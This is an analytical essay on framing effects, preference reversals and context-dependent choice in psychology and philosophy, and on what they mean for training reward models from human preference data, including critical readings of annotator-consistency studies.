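A frame is one of several ways of describing the same options. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both versions describe the same outcomes, yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain programme and 78 per cent of the second chose the gamble.

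Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in both hypothetical and real choices about money. They hold that a rational person's preference should not reverse when only the frame changes, a requirement that Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call the "invariance criterion of rational choice". Whether it can ever be reasonable to respond to a frame is a separate question. The Many Labs project repeated the disease experiment with 36 samples of participants in 2014 and found the same effect, though about half as large as in the original.

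A reward model trained only on the "saved" group's answers would score the certain programme 0.94 points above the gamble. Trained only on the "die" group's answers, it would score the programme 1.27 points below the gamble. If it were trained on equal numbers of answers from both groups, with no information about the wording, it would score the programme 0.12 points below, which is close to indifference even though each group had a clear preference. A counterfactual invariance constraint, which prevents the score from changing with the wording, would lead to the same near-tie. The model would then be consistent, but its designer still wouldn't know which group, if either, had expressed what people value.

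The disease problem is a moral case, and philosophers disagree about what such results show about moral judgement in general. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that most moral judgements do not change with the frame. Her reply depends on how many people change their answer, not just on whether the frame has an effect. In the disease problem, the share choosing the certain programme falls from 72 to 22 per cent. That whole difference is explained if half of all people switch from certainty to the gamble and the other half give the same answer under both frames. Few studies of moral judgement find a difference this large, so the share of people whose answer does not change is usually higher.

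A 2021 meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues is broadly consistent with this. It pooled many experiments on moral judgement and found that describing outcomes positively or negatively had a moderate average effect. After correction for journals' preference for positive results, a small effect remained, around a fifth of a standard deviation. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size would mean about 54 per cent say yes under one wording and 46 per cent under the other.

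Comparing two groups in this way reveals only the net change. The percentages in the disease problem would be the same if 72 per cent of people switched from certainty to the gamble, 22 per cent switched the other way, and only 6 per cent chose the same option both times. That is very unlikely, but to rule it out one has to put both versions to the same people. For value learning, the direction of the change matters as much as the number of people who change. If a thousand annotators all read the "saved" version, their answers will lean towards the certain option, and adding a thousand more who read the same version won't correct this. Showing each version to half of the annotators would balance the lean, but a developer can do this only after noticing that there are two versions.

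In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The scores separated positive words from one another more finely than negative ones, and a negatively worded prompt reversed this pattern. The paper compares this to human framing effects. The comparison is suggestive, but a prompt about bad things is a different question from a prompt about good things, and a model may sensibly make finer distinctions among plausible answers than among implausible ones.

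### Changing the order or the form of the answer

An annotator who prefers whichever of two responses comes first may be settling for the first acceptable one, or judging the second by the standard of the first. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of a problem with how the annotator is doing the task. Developers can randomise the order, which turns a consistent lean towards the first response into noise.

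Randomising won't help if people weigh different considerations depending on how they are asked to answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets in which one bet was more likely to win and the other had a bigger prize. An invented example is a pair offering an 80 per cent chance of £5 and a 10 per cent chance of £40, each worth £4 on average. Across three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet more likely to win often put a higher price on the other one. The experiments varied whether the students named buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

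Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize counts for less. They later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). The casino study included bets with negative as well as positive expected value. The effect therefore isn't confined to students or to bets worth taking.

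No single set of scores fits both the choices and the prices, because the choices imply a higher score for the bet with the likelier win and the prices imply a higher score for the bet with the bigger prize. A developer who collected both and kept only the features with the same weight in each would have to discard the size of the prize, even though it is plainly a reason to value a bet.

Ratings and comparisons of ordinary goods can also conflict. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people about two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set valued the smaller set more highly, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. Hsee argued that people can easily see that a set has broken pieces, but can't easily tell whether 31 intact pieces is a lot without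 another set to compare it with. A 2023 replication confirmed the result for separate judgements, but found no significant preference for the larger set when people saw both. Developers train reward models on both ratings and comparisons, and these results are a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

Paul Slovic drew a general conclusion from such findings in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). If two equally good ways of asking produce opposite rankings, he argued, it is unclear in what sense a ranking existed before anyone asked. He thought people often put a preference together while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one from memory. Such a constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because the person does respond to something about the options, and the answer carries some information about what she cares about,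 even if another question would have brought out something else.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of a question affects people's comparisons, a kind of data used to train AI systems. Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for every coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving, in groups that differed only in the question they answered. One group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

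The question about immediate outcomes was meant to make people count only the points earned on the path they saw, and it shifted answers that way by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making was meant to make people judge how far a path fell short of the best possible play. It moved answers in the intended direction, but not significantly. In a follow-up with ten people per question, the vehicle could enter tunnels that took it to random places. The researchers kept the question about decision-making and replaced the one about immediate outcomes with "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question shifted answers significantly in its intended direction, though the new one shifted them significantly towards the pattern that the decision-making question was meant to produce.

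These groups are very small, and the three questions are not rewordings of one question. A path can have good immediate outcomes and still reflect poor decisions, so someone can favour it under one question and reject it under another without contradicting herself. The experiment is better evidence that a reward model learns the answer to whatever question its developers asked. People in all three groups also knew the same scoring rules, so the question probably changed how they turned points into answers. Most preference data come from people who were given no scoring system, which makes it much harder to say what stays fixed when the question changes.

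### Ratings of prompts and AI responses

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains their scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

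One PRISM participant three times rated an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the assistant greeted the user and offered to help, giving scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, since it is hard to think of a preference about a polite greeting that would produce scores across the whole scale. But participants often saw responses from several models side by side, so a low score could simply mean that another model's greeting was nicer.

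The two headline percentages probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the participant scored different responses to the same prompt and could have had good reasons to score them differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues repeated the count on a much larger pool of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate rose to about 55 per cent, perhaps because most of those pairs also had different responses.

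The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. Four pairs were similar but not equivalent. In one, both prompts asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one specified much more graphic detail. In 27 per cent of the 392 observations on these four pairs, people rated the worse prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. The paper's detailed analysis classes these ratings as consistent, but its headline figure counts every difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies therefore seem to be people noticing a real difference.

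The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each asked for the same thing in different words. The two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8 per cent of the 281 observations, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5 per cent, and by more than 30 in 16.7 per cent. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

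The reactor prompts had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted people in one direction. But two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22 per cent of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Two harmless questions about bank executives both averaged 6.2. In the software and bank pairs, individuals' scores varied but the average hardly moved, so a model trained on many annotators would learn much the same thing from either wording. The pairs also may not all be equivalent, because one of the software prompts says that the person will not exploit the weaknesses, and the researchers elsewhere count such reassurance as a reason for a lower score.

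Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 PRISM cases in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response by the same model to the same prompt. They judged the likely cause to be a non-attitude in 25 cases, a constructed preference in 14, a mistake in using the scale in 4, and a genuine but unsettled preference in 1. In a typical case of constructed preference, one participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to an evasive answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or unhelpful, depending on what the participant had in mind at the time.

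These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers treated generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as one sign of a non-attitude, and all 18 generic cases were classed as non-attitudes. More important for value learning, only 4 of the 44 cases concerned moral or political values, and none of those 4 was classed as a non-attitude. The clearest evidence that people answer without a preference therefore comes from small talk and simple factual questions, where little depends on what a reward model learns.

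Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to test whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that annotator's scores. Most annotators varied less within themes than in random groups, which is some evidence that their ratings had a structure. The less consistent half of annotators, by this measure, gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

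An appendix to the paper reports a simulation with five annotators per prompt. Choosing them only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and choosing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6 per cent may be the two counts added together (28 of 150). If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed about 11 per cent of the verdicts.

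The measure is questionable because it compares scores for different prompts rather than repeated scores for the same prompt. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt about child abuse a score close to 100 will look more consistent than one who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe prompts. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, which Ghafouri and colleagues take to mean that unstable judgements push the results towards permissiveness. If making distinctions lowers an annotator's consistency score, filtering by that score would remove some of the most careful annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

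They also ran their own survey, in which people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The ratings shifted significantly for one pair but not the other. With only 15 participants, the survey adds little.

Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among annotators who had passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Age, education, income, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. In PluriHarms, the theme mattered more than the annotator. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting better annotators, and should look first at which questions produce unstable answers.

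### Weak preferences and missing ones

Economists have long been able to accommodate such results with random utility models, in which the value a person puts on an option varies a little each time she considers it, so she may choose differently on different days. Bradley–Terry is one such model. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, it infers a weak preference for A, with a lead of about 1.1 points, rather than treating the fourth answer as a mistake. On this view, self-contradiction doesn't threaten value learning, because the model uses it to infer that a preference is weak.

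Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where the answer varies because different legitimate considerations come to mind. But they argue that a random utility model fails to distinguish these from two other cases. One is the non-attitude, where the person has no preference. The other is variation caused by the wording or the order of presentation, which a reward model should not learn. They add that the distinction would still be needed with a more elaborate noise model, because the cases call for different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude but reword a badly worded question and ask it again.

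Their point about non-attitudes is the less worrying of the two. Suppose 80 per cent of the annotators who have a view prefer A, which gives A a lead of 1.39 points. If half of all annotators have no view and choose at random, A will win 65 per cent of the comparisons and its lead will shrink to 0.62. The model still ranks A first, but the data now look as if everybody had a mild opinion, so it underestimates how strongly people feel. This can do harm when an assistant has to trade one consideration against another.

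When people's answers change with the wording, their ranking of the options can reverse, as in the disease problem. A random utility model can include wording as a further influence on people's choices, but only if the data contain more than one wording of the same question, and ordinary preference data rarely do. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in most widely used datasets the same person seldom rates the same response twice.

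### Which kinds of stability the tests count against

Of the four kinds of stability, these results count most clearly against stable verdicts. People's verdicts on the same case can change with the wording, the answer format or the date. But on the equivalent PluriHarms prompts, seven in ten observations stayed within 15 points, and framing seems to have a small effect on moral judgements on average.

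The preference reversals are also evidence against stable weights, because the size of the prize matters more to people when they name a price than when they choose. Retesting alone can't show that weights are unstable. If someone scores the same response differently in March and June, they may have changed how they weigh its features, or their weights may be the same and their answers slightly noisy.

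Whether these tests count against a stable rule depends on which inputs the rule may use. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which way people would reverse, and Tversky and Kahneman found that choices shifted in a regular direction when the options were described in deaths instead of lives saved. So a rule that includes the wording and the form of the answer might well be stable, and it would predict people's answers better than a rule without them. But a model that followed it would recommend the certain programme to a minister whose briefing mentions survivors and the gamble to one whose briefing mentions deaths. Hardly anyone would accept the wording as a reason for giving different advice. Non-attitudes are a different problem, because someone who answers at random is not following any rule.

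None of the tests is evidence against a stable process behind people's judgements. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation assumes one, in which people who name a price start from the most prominent number and adjust it. Slovic's view that people construct their preferences is also a claim about how they regularly arrive at answers. If he is right, what stays the same from one question to the next may be mostly the way people form judgements. A reward model learns only from the finished judgements, which don't show that process directly.

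## Deciding which changes of context should change a choice

Someone who chooses differently when the context changes may have made an error, or may have responded to a reason that is present in only one of the contexts. An invariance constraint treats both cases the same way. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have developed several ways to tell them apart. The simplest is to check whether two wordings of a question gave people different information. If they did, that explains the different answers without a theory of rational choice.

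### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true exactly when the other is, as with "85 per cent of patients survive" and "15 per cent of patients die". Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that responding differently to two such descriptions is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

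The argument rests on Bayes' rule. Suppose a speaker can use description A or description B, and let $C$ be a fact that matters to the choice, for example that a treatment works better than the usual one. If speakers use A more often when $C$ is true than when it is false, it follows that

$$P(C \mid \text{speaker said A}) > P(C \mid \text{speaker said B}).$$

A listener who ignored the wording would be throwing away evidence.

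Speakers do seem to choose their words in this way. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing effects and rationality*, people rolled a die six times and reported the results. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83 per cent of people mentioned the black rolls if black was the rarer colour on their die, but only 36 per cent did if black was the more common colour. A listener who thinks the two dice equally likely should therefore put the chance that black is the rarer colour at about 70 per cent if she hears "black three times out of six", and at about 21 per cent if she hears "white three times out of six".

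Listeners pick this up without being aware of it. The researchers gave people a full glass and an empty one, and those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full than those asked for "a half-full cup". Wording can also work as a recommendation. In an older experiment, managers gave a research team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe either a superb team or a hopeless one, both with the same record, and those describing the superb team were much more likely to mention its successes.

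None of this shows that such inferences cause the change in people's judgements. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether they do by separating the inference from the wording. Students read that a basketball player had either made 40 per cent of his shots or missed 60 per cent, and that this record was "quite unusual". On a scale from 0 to 10, students who read "made" rated him 4.93 on average, and those who read "missed" rated him 3.42. Other students read one of the two versions and only guessed how a typical player performs. Their average guesses were 42 per cent of shots made after reading "made" and 49 per cent after reading "missed". The researchers then passed each guess to a new student. These new students all read the same description, that the player had made 40 per cent and missed 60 per cent, but their average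 ratings were 5.50 if the guess came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". In standard deviations, this effect was about half as large as the original one, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

If people respond to wording because it carries information, they should respond to it less when they have reason to distrust the speaker. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with a total of 1,211 participants. Framing effects were consistently smaller when speaker and listener were competing than when they were cooperating. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording should also make it less informative, but this reduced the effect only some of the time. People apparently treat wording as evidence, but they don't always discount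 it when it is less informative.

What a listener infers can also be false. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people read a report either that girls do as well as boys at maths, which treats boys as the standard, or that boys do as well as girls. People who were better at detecting such implications in a separate test were more likely to say that the group used as the standard was naturally better at maths. Among people who did not mention these sentences when asked what had influenced them, 77 per cent chose boys as naturally better after the first version and 35 per cent after the second. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51 and 29 per cent, probably because some had noticed the implication and rejected it. According to *On glasses half full or half empty*, we should judge whether the listener interpreted the words reasonably, rather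 than judging the choice itself. A reasonable reader of the first version might conclude that the writer assumes boys are better, without concluding that they are.

Whether value learning should ignore a question's wording depends largely on how the wording was chosen. If a developer randomly assigns annotators one of two versions of a question, the choice of version carries no information about the case, even if annotators react as though it did. If users write their own prompts, the wording may reflect what they already know or fear. For example, a person who asks an assistant about a treatment's death rate may have heard that the treatment is unusually dangerous. Making the score ignore wording therefore corrects the annotators' mistake, but it might discard useful evidence when applied to users' prompts.

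### Reading "200 will be saved" as "at least 200"

It is less clear that information leakage can explain the disease problem, where people favoured the certain programme when outcomes were described as lives "saved" and the gamble when they were described as people who would "die". Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. However, people usually mentioned both survivors and deaths when describing the gamble, whereas the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) still regard information leakage in such problems as unproven.

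David Mandel proposed a different explanation in 2014. The two versions match only if the numbers are exact, so that if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. But people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. Anyone who reads the problem this way will think that the certain programme saves at least 200 people in one version and, because at least 400 die, at most 200 in the other. They can then sensibly choose it in the first version and reject it in the second.

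*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) summarises an experiment in which people considered a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone and then said how they had understood the number in the certain option. Sixty-four per cent had read it as "at least", 30 per cent as "exactly" and 6 per cent as "at most". Only the "at least" readers showed a framing effect. Another group read a version that accounted for everybody, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Only 24 per cent of them read the number as "at least", and the framing effect disappeared.

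The second result is weaker than it looks, because a sentence that mentions both the saved and the unsaved removes the ambiguity but also combines the two frames. Adding the word "exactly" is a cleaner test. Mandel tried this too, with about 38 people in each group. With the original wording, 58 per cent chose the certain programme under "saved" and 26 per cent under "die". With "exactly", 59 and 43 per cent did. The gap shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". They also report that when a colleague used "exactly" in classroom versions with 250 students over two years, 63 per cent chose the certain programme under "saved" and 25 per cent under "die".

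The "at least" reading therefore probably explains some people's answers but not most of the effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that the reading is implausible for gambles about money, where similar effects occur. Mandel's method of asking people what they took the options to mean would still be worth copying when collecting preference data, because two annotators who understood a prompt differently have not disagreed about its value.

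### Menus that change what an option means

A person may have the same information about an option and still choose differently because the other options have changed. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit bowl. She would like it but takes nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

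Call taking nothing $x$, taking a particular apple $y$, and taking the other apple $z$. The guest picks $y$ from $\{x,y,z\}$ but $x$ from $\{x,y\}$. This violates a standard consistency condition that economists call contraction consistency, or property α. If someone chooses an option from a large set, she should still choose it from any smaller set that contains it:

$$y \in C(S) \ \text{ and } \ y \in T \subseteq S \ \Longrightarrow\ y \in C(T),$$

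where $C(S)$ stands for the options a person is willing to choose from the set $S$. As with the bets and their prices, no fixed scores can reproduce both of the guest's choices, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat her good manners as noise.

In Sen's other examples, the context changes the choice for different reasons. Someone who likes cake but doesn't want to seem greedy takes the second-largest slice, and so takes a smaller one if the host removes the largest. Someone else accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, so this case is close to information leakage. A third person refuses food in order to fast, which is possible only if there is food to refuse. Sen concluded that one cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing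 what the person was trying to do.

Preference data contain cases like the tea invitation. An annotator may be content with an answer about a painkiller until she sees that the competing answer warns of a dangerous interaction with alcohol. She then marks the first answer down. She has learned a fact about the painkiller, and the first answer was just as incomplete before she knew it. The reward model should therefore give that answer the lower score whatever it appears next to. In the apple example, by contrast, the higher and lower evaluations are both correct because they apply to different bowls.

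### How finely to describe an outcome

The guest can easily defend herself by saying that "taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" are different options, so she never ranked the same pair in two ways. The philosopher John Broome showed in the early 1990s that the same defence can be used for circular preferences, which most theories of rational choice forbid. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers climbing to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. Maurice replies that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the Alps, so there are four outcomes instead of three and his preferences among them are not circular.

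Anyone can use Maurice's reply, including a person who reverses her choice in the disease problem. She could say that saving 200 people after reading about survivors is a different outcome from saving 200 people after reading about deaths. If every difference in circumstances makes a different outcome, the requirement of consistency rules out nothing. An invariance constraint also rules out nothing when the model takes every detail of the context as an input.

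Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, and so may leaving another guest without an apple. Changing "200 saved" to "400 die" presumably is not, if it conveys nothing new. Consistency then constrains preferences again, but only with an added rule about which differences can justify a preference. That rule is a value judgement that is not contained in the choices themselves. Broome used this point against philosophers who hold that reason requires people's preferences to be consistent but never requires any particular preference. They cannot say what counts as inconsistent without first saying that some preferences are unjustified.

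Maurice's own choices cannot settle the matter either, because they cannot show whether he prefers one way of staying at home to the other. Each way is defined by what else was on offer, so he can never be offered both at once.

Kahneman came close to Broome's solution. In a passage from 2000 that McKenzie and colleagues quote, he explains that he and Tversky decided to let the people making the choices consider both versions of a problem and judge whether the difference was important enough to justify different answers. Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who saw their own framing effects wished to be rid of them, but they reported no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment that did report figures, published by the psychologist Deborah Frisch in 1993. Among people whose choice had changed in the disease problem, 69 per cent in one study and 47 per cent in another said that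 the two versions deserved the same answer.

McKenzie and colleagues have since asked the question again in their own experiments, in some of which they explained the arguments on each side. In one, people judged whether a patient should let a doctor's choice between "80 per cent cured" and "20 per cent remain sick" influence her. Just over half thought that it would be in her interest, and reading the arguments made no significant difference. In another, people answered both versions of the disease problem and then rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, with 1.3 among those who had changed their answer and 0.1 among those who had not. These ratings come only from the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, and McKenzie and colleagues mention another study that took a different approach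 and got rather different results.

These findings undermine the claim that people plainly disown their framing effects. They don't show that the effects are justified, since people have a motive to defend an answer they have just given. Applying Broome's rule by asking annotators has the advantage that they make the value judgement, not the developer. Different annotators may give different answers.

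### When a frame draws attention to a real reason

Two descriptions of the same options can convey the same facts and still each bring out something that matters, even to a person who knows they are equivalent. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022 that it can then be rational to choose differently under each description. In his main example, which comes from Aeschylus, the goddess Artemis has becalmed the Greek fleet, and Agamemnon can free it only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

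Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He thinks they do not form a true cycle because people have preferences between outcomes as they frame them, not between bare outcomes. Each frame engages different emotions and makes a different reason prominent. When a situation is too complex for any single value or larger frame to take in all the reasons, he thinks a many-sided response is the correct one. His defence excludes the standard laboratory framing effects because people in those cases typically fail to notice that the options are the same and back down when they learn that they are, though Frisch's figures suggest that many do not back down.

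The most serious objection also rests on Agamemnon's knowledge. One commentary published with the article argues that since Bermúdez's characters know that both frames describe one outcome, they can evaluate the outcome itself and form preferences about it, not only about its framed versions. Broome's rule supports this. When Maurice turns down the Alps, something is true of staying at home that is not true when he turns down Rome. But the sacrifice is both a killing and an act of obedience under either description. Both reasons are always present, and a person who loses sight of one when the description changes has made a mistake about her own situation.

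Bermúdez can answer that Agamemnon has not lost sight of anything but has no way to combine the two reasons into one verdict. That seems right about some dilemmas, but it shows only that he is torn, not that his choice should depend on which description he uses. Another commentary argues that, in practice, people can reason well with several frames only if they have some control over which ones they use, and that their surroundings often severely limit that control. For example, an annotator who reads only one version of a question does not choose its frame.

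A more modest defence does not rely on preferences between framed outcomes. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, replied to Bermúdez that the demand for the same choice under every description assumes complete preferences, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can fail. A person's values can conflict, as Agamemnon's do, or they can be imprecise. Suppose someone thinks the first of two qualities matters between two and three times as much as the second. An option that scores 5 on both is then better than one that scores 4 on the first and 6 on the second. But it is neither better nor worse than one that scores 4 and 7.5, because that depends on the exact weight, about which she has no view. If she picks one of these last two options under one description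 and the other under a different description, neither choice is an error.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent, and slightly improving one option can distinguish them. The improvement settles the choice for someone who was exactly indifferent, but the person with no preference still has none, since raising 7.5 to 7.6 doesn't put the second option ahead for every weight between two and three. A reward model can't represent this difference, because its scores always make one option better or the two exactly equal. If trained on her choices, it might learn a weight of 2.5, which implies a precise trade-off that she never made.

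### Two routes from context to choice

Context has now affected choices by changing the options and by changing what people attend to. Franz Dietrich and Christian List published a model in 2016 that keeps these apart. A person in context $K$ has a set $M(K)$ of properties that motivate her there. She also has one ranking of combinations of properties, $\succeq$, which stays the same in every context. She chooses an option $x$ if

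$$\{P \in M(K) : x \text{ has } P \text{ in } K\} \ \succeq\ \{P \in M(K) : y \text{ has } P \text{ in } K\}$$

for every other available option $y$. In words, she looks only at the properties that motivate her in that context, and picks the option whose combination of them she ranks highest.

Context can affect a choice in two ways. The properties in $M(K)$ may concern the relation between an option and its context, such as being the last apple in the bowl. Dietrich and List call this context-regarding motivation. Alternatively, $M(K)$ may vary, so that a property motivates the person in one context and not in another, which they call context-variant motivation. If the dinner guest always cares about not taking the last apple, her motivation is context-regarding, and her odd choices follow from one unchanging set of concerns. Someone who thinks about survivors when she reads "saved" and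 about deaths when she reads "die" has a context-variant motivation.

Some changes of the first kind should be removed, and some of the second kind should be kept. An annotator who always gives lower marks to answers written for people with foreign names has a stable, context-regarding motivation, but a value-learning system should not learn it. A parole officer who overlooks a prisoner's age until a report mentions it has a context-variant motivation, and the report has improved her judgement. We can use the model to explain where a change came from, but deciding whether the change was justified still takes moral judgement, as it does under Broome's rule.

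Choices often don't show even what caused the change. The guest may always care whether an apple is the last one, or she may care about manners in general but remember them only when a bowl looks nearly empty. Both accounts fit both of her choices, but they can predict different choices in new cases, such as when the host mentions manners while the bowl is still full. Dietrich and List consider such predictions about unobserved contexts an advantage of their model, but testing them requires new observations.

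A learner might have very clean comparisons in which 70 per cent of people choose response A over response B in one context and 30 per cent do in another. This difference could arise because a randomly assigned wording misled people, because users' wording revealed what they knew, because a menu made one of the responses rude, or because people had no settled preference and went along with whatever the question suggested. If the two contexts are equally common and the score cannot depend on context, the responses tie in all four cases. The tie is reasonable in the first case and perhaps the last, although in the last it records an indifference that people don't feel. In the second and third cases, it discards the reason for the choice.

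More comparisons of the same kind would not rule out any of the four explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a more general limit of this kind on separating an agent's values from its biases. Other kinds of evidence can rule out some of the explanations. A designer can record who chose the wording, ask people how they understood the options, show them both versions together, or improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes. Even if people knew the same facts in both contexts and had a settled view in each, the designer still has to decide whether the difference between the contexts should matter.

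## Whether a moral consideration counts the same in every case

An invariance constraint on weights relies on a moral assumption as well as a statistical one. The moral assumption is that a consideration such as a promise or a lie counts for the same amount in every case. Moral philosophers have debated this assumption, and some reject it outright.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one respect

In 1975 James Rachels asked whether killing someone is worse in itself than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. The cases are otherwise alike, and Jones seems to have behaved as badly as Smith. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between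 killing and letting die has no moral weight, so it can't be what makes active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

To make what the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls a contrast argument, one compares the verdicts on two cases that differ in a single factor, takes the difference as that factor's weight, and then applies the weight to other cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar when they had a language model exaggerate one feature of a response and asked people which version they preferred. The comparison is sound enough if the two cases are otherwise alike, but it is doubtful that the resulting weight applies to all other cases.

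Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a similar pair of cases, in which Alfred kills his wife by putting cleaning fluid in her coffee and Bert, who also wants his wife dead, only lets her die. She showed in 1976 why such a pair can't settle whether killing is in general worse than letting die. In her comparison, one woman cuts off a man's head because she wants him dead, and another, for the same reason, punches a man on the nose, knowing that a peculiar medical condition will make the punch fatal. The two women have behaved equally badly, but that doesn't show that cutting off heads is in general no worse than punching noses.

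### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, pointed out that the last step of a contrast argument assumes what he calls the ubiquity thesis, that a factor which makes a difference anywhere makes a difference everywhere. If that were true, a single pair of cases in which killing is no worse than letting die would prove that killing is never worse in itself.

But other pairs suggest the opposite. In one of Kagan's, a man in a boat sees a woman drowning and leaves her there because the rocks near her would damage his boat. In the matching case, his boat is about to hit her, and he stays on course because steering away would take him onto the rocks. Most people think he acts worse in the second case. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair would show that killing is worse than letting die in every case, while the bathtub pair would show that it is never worse.

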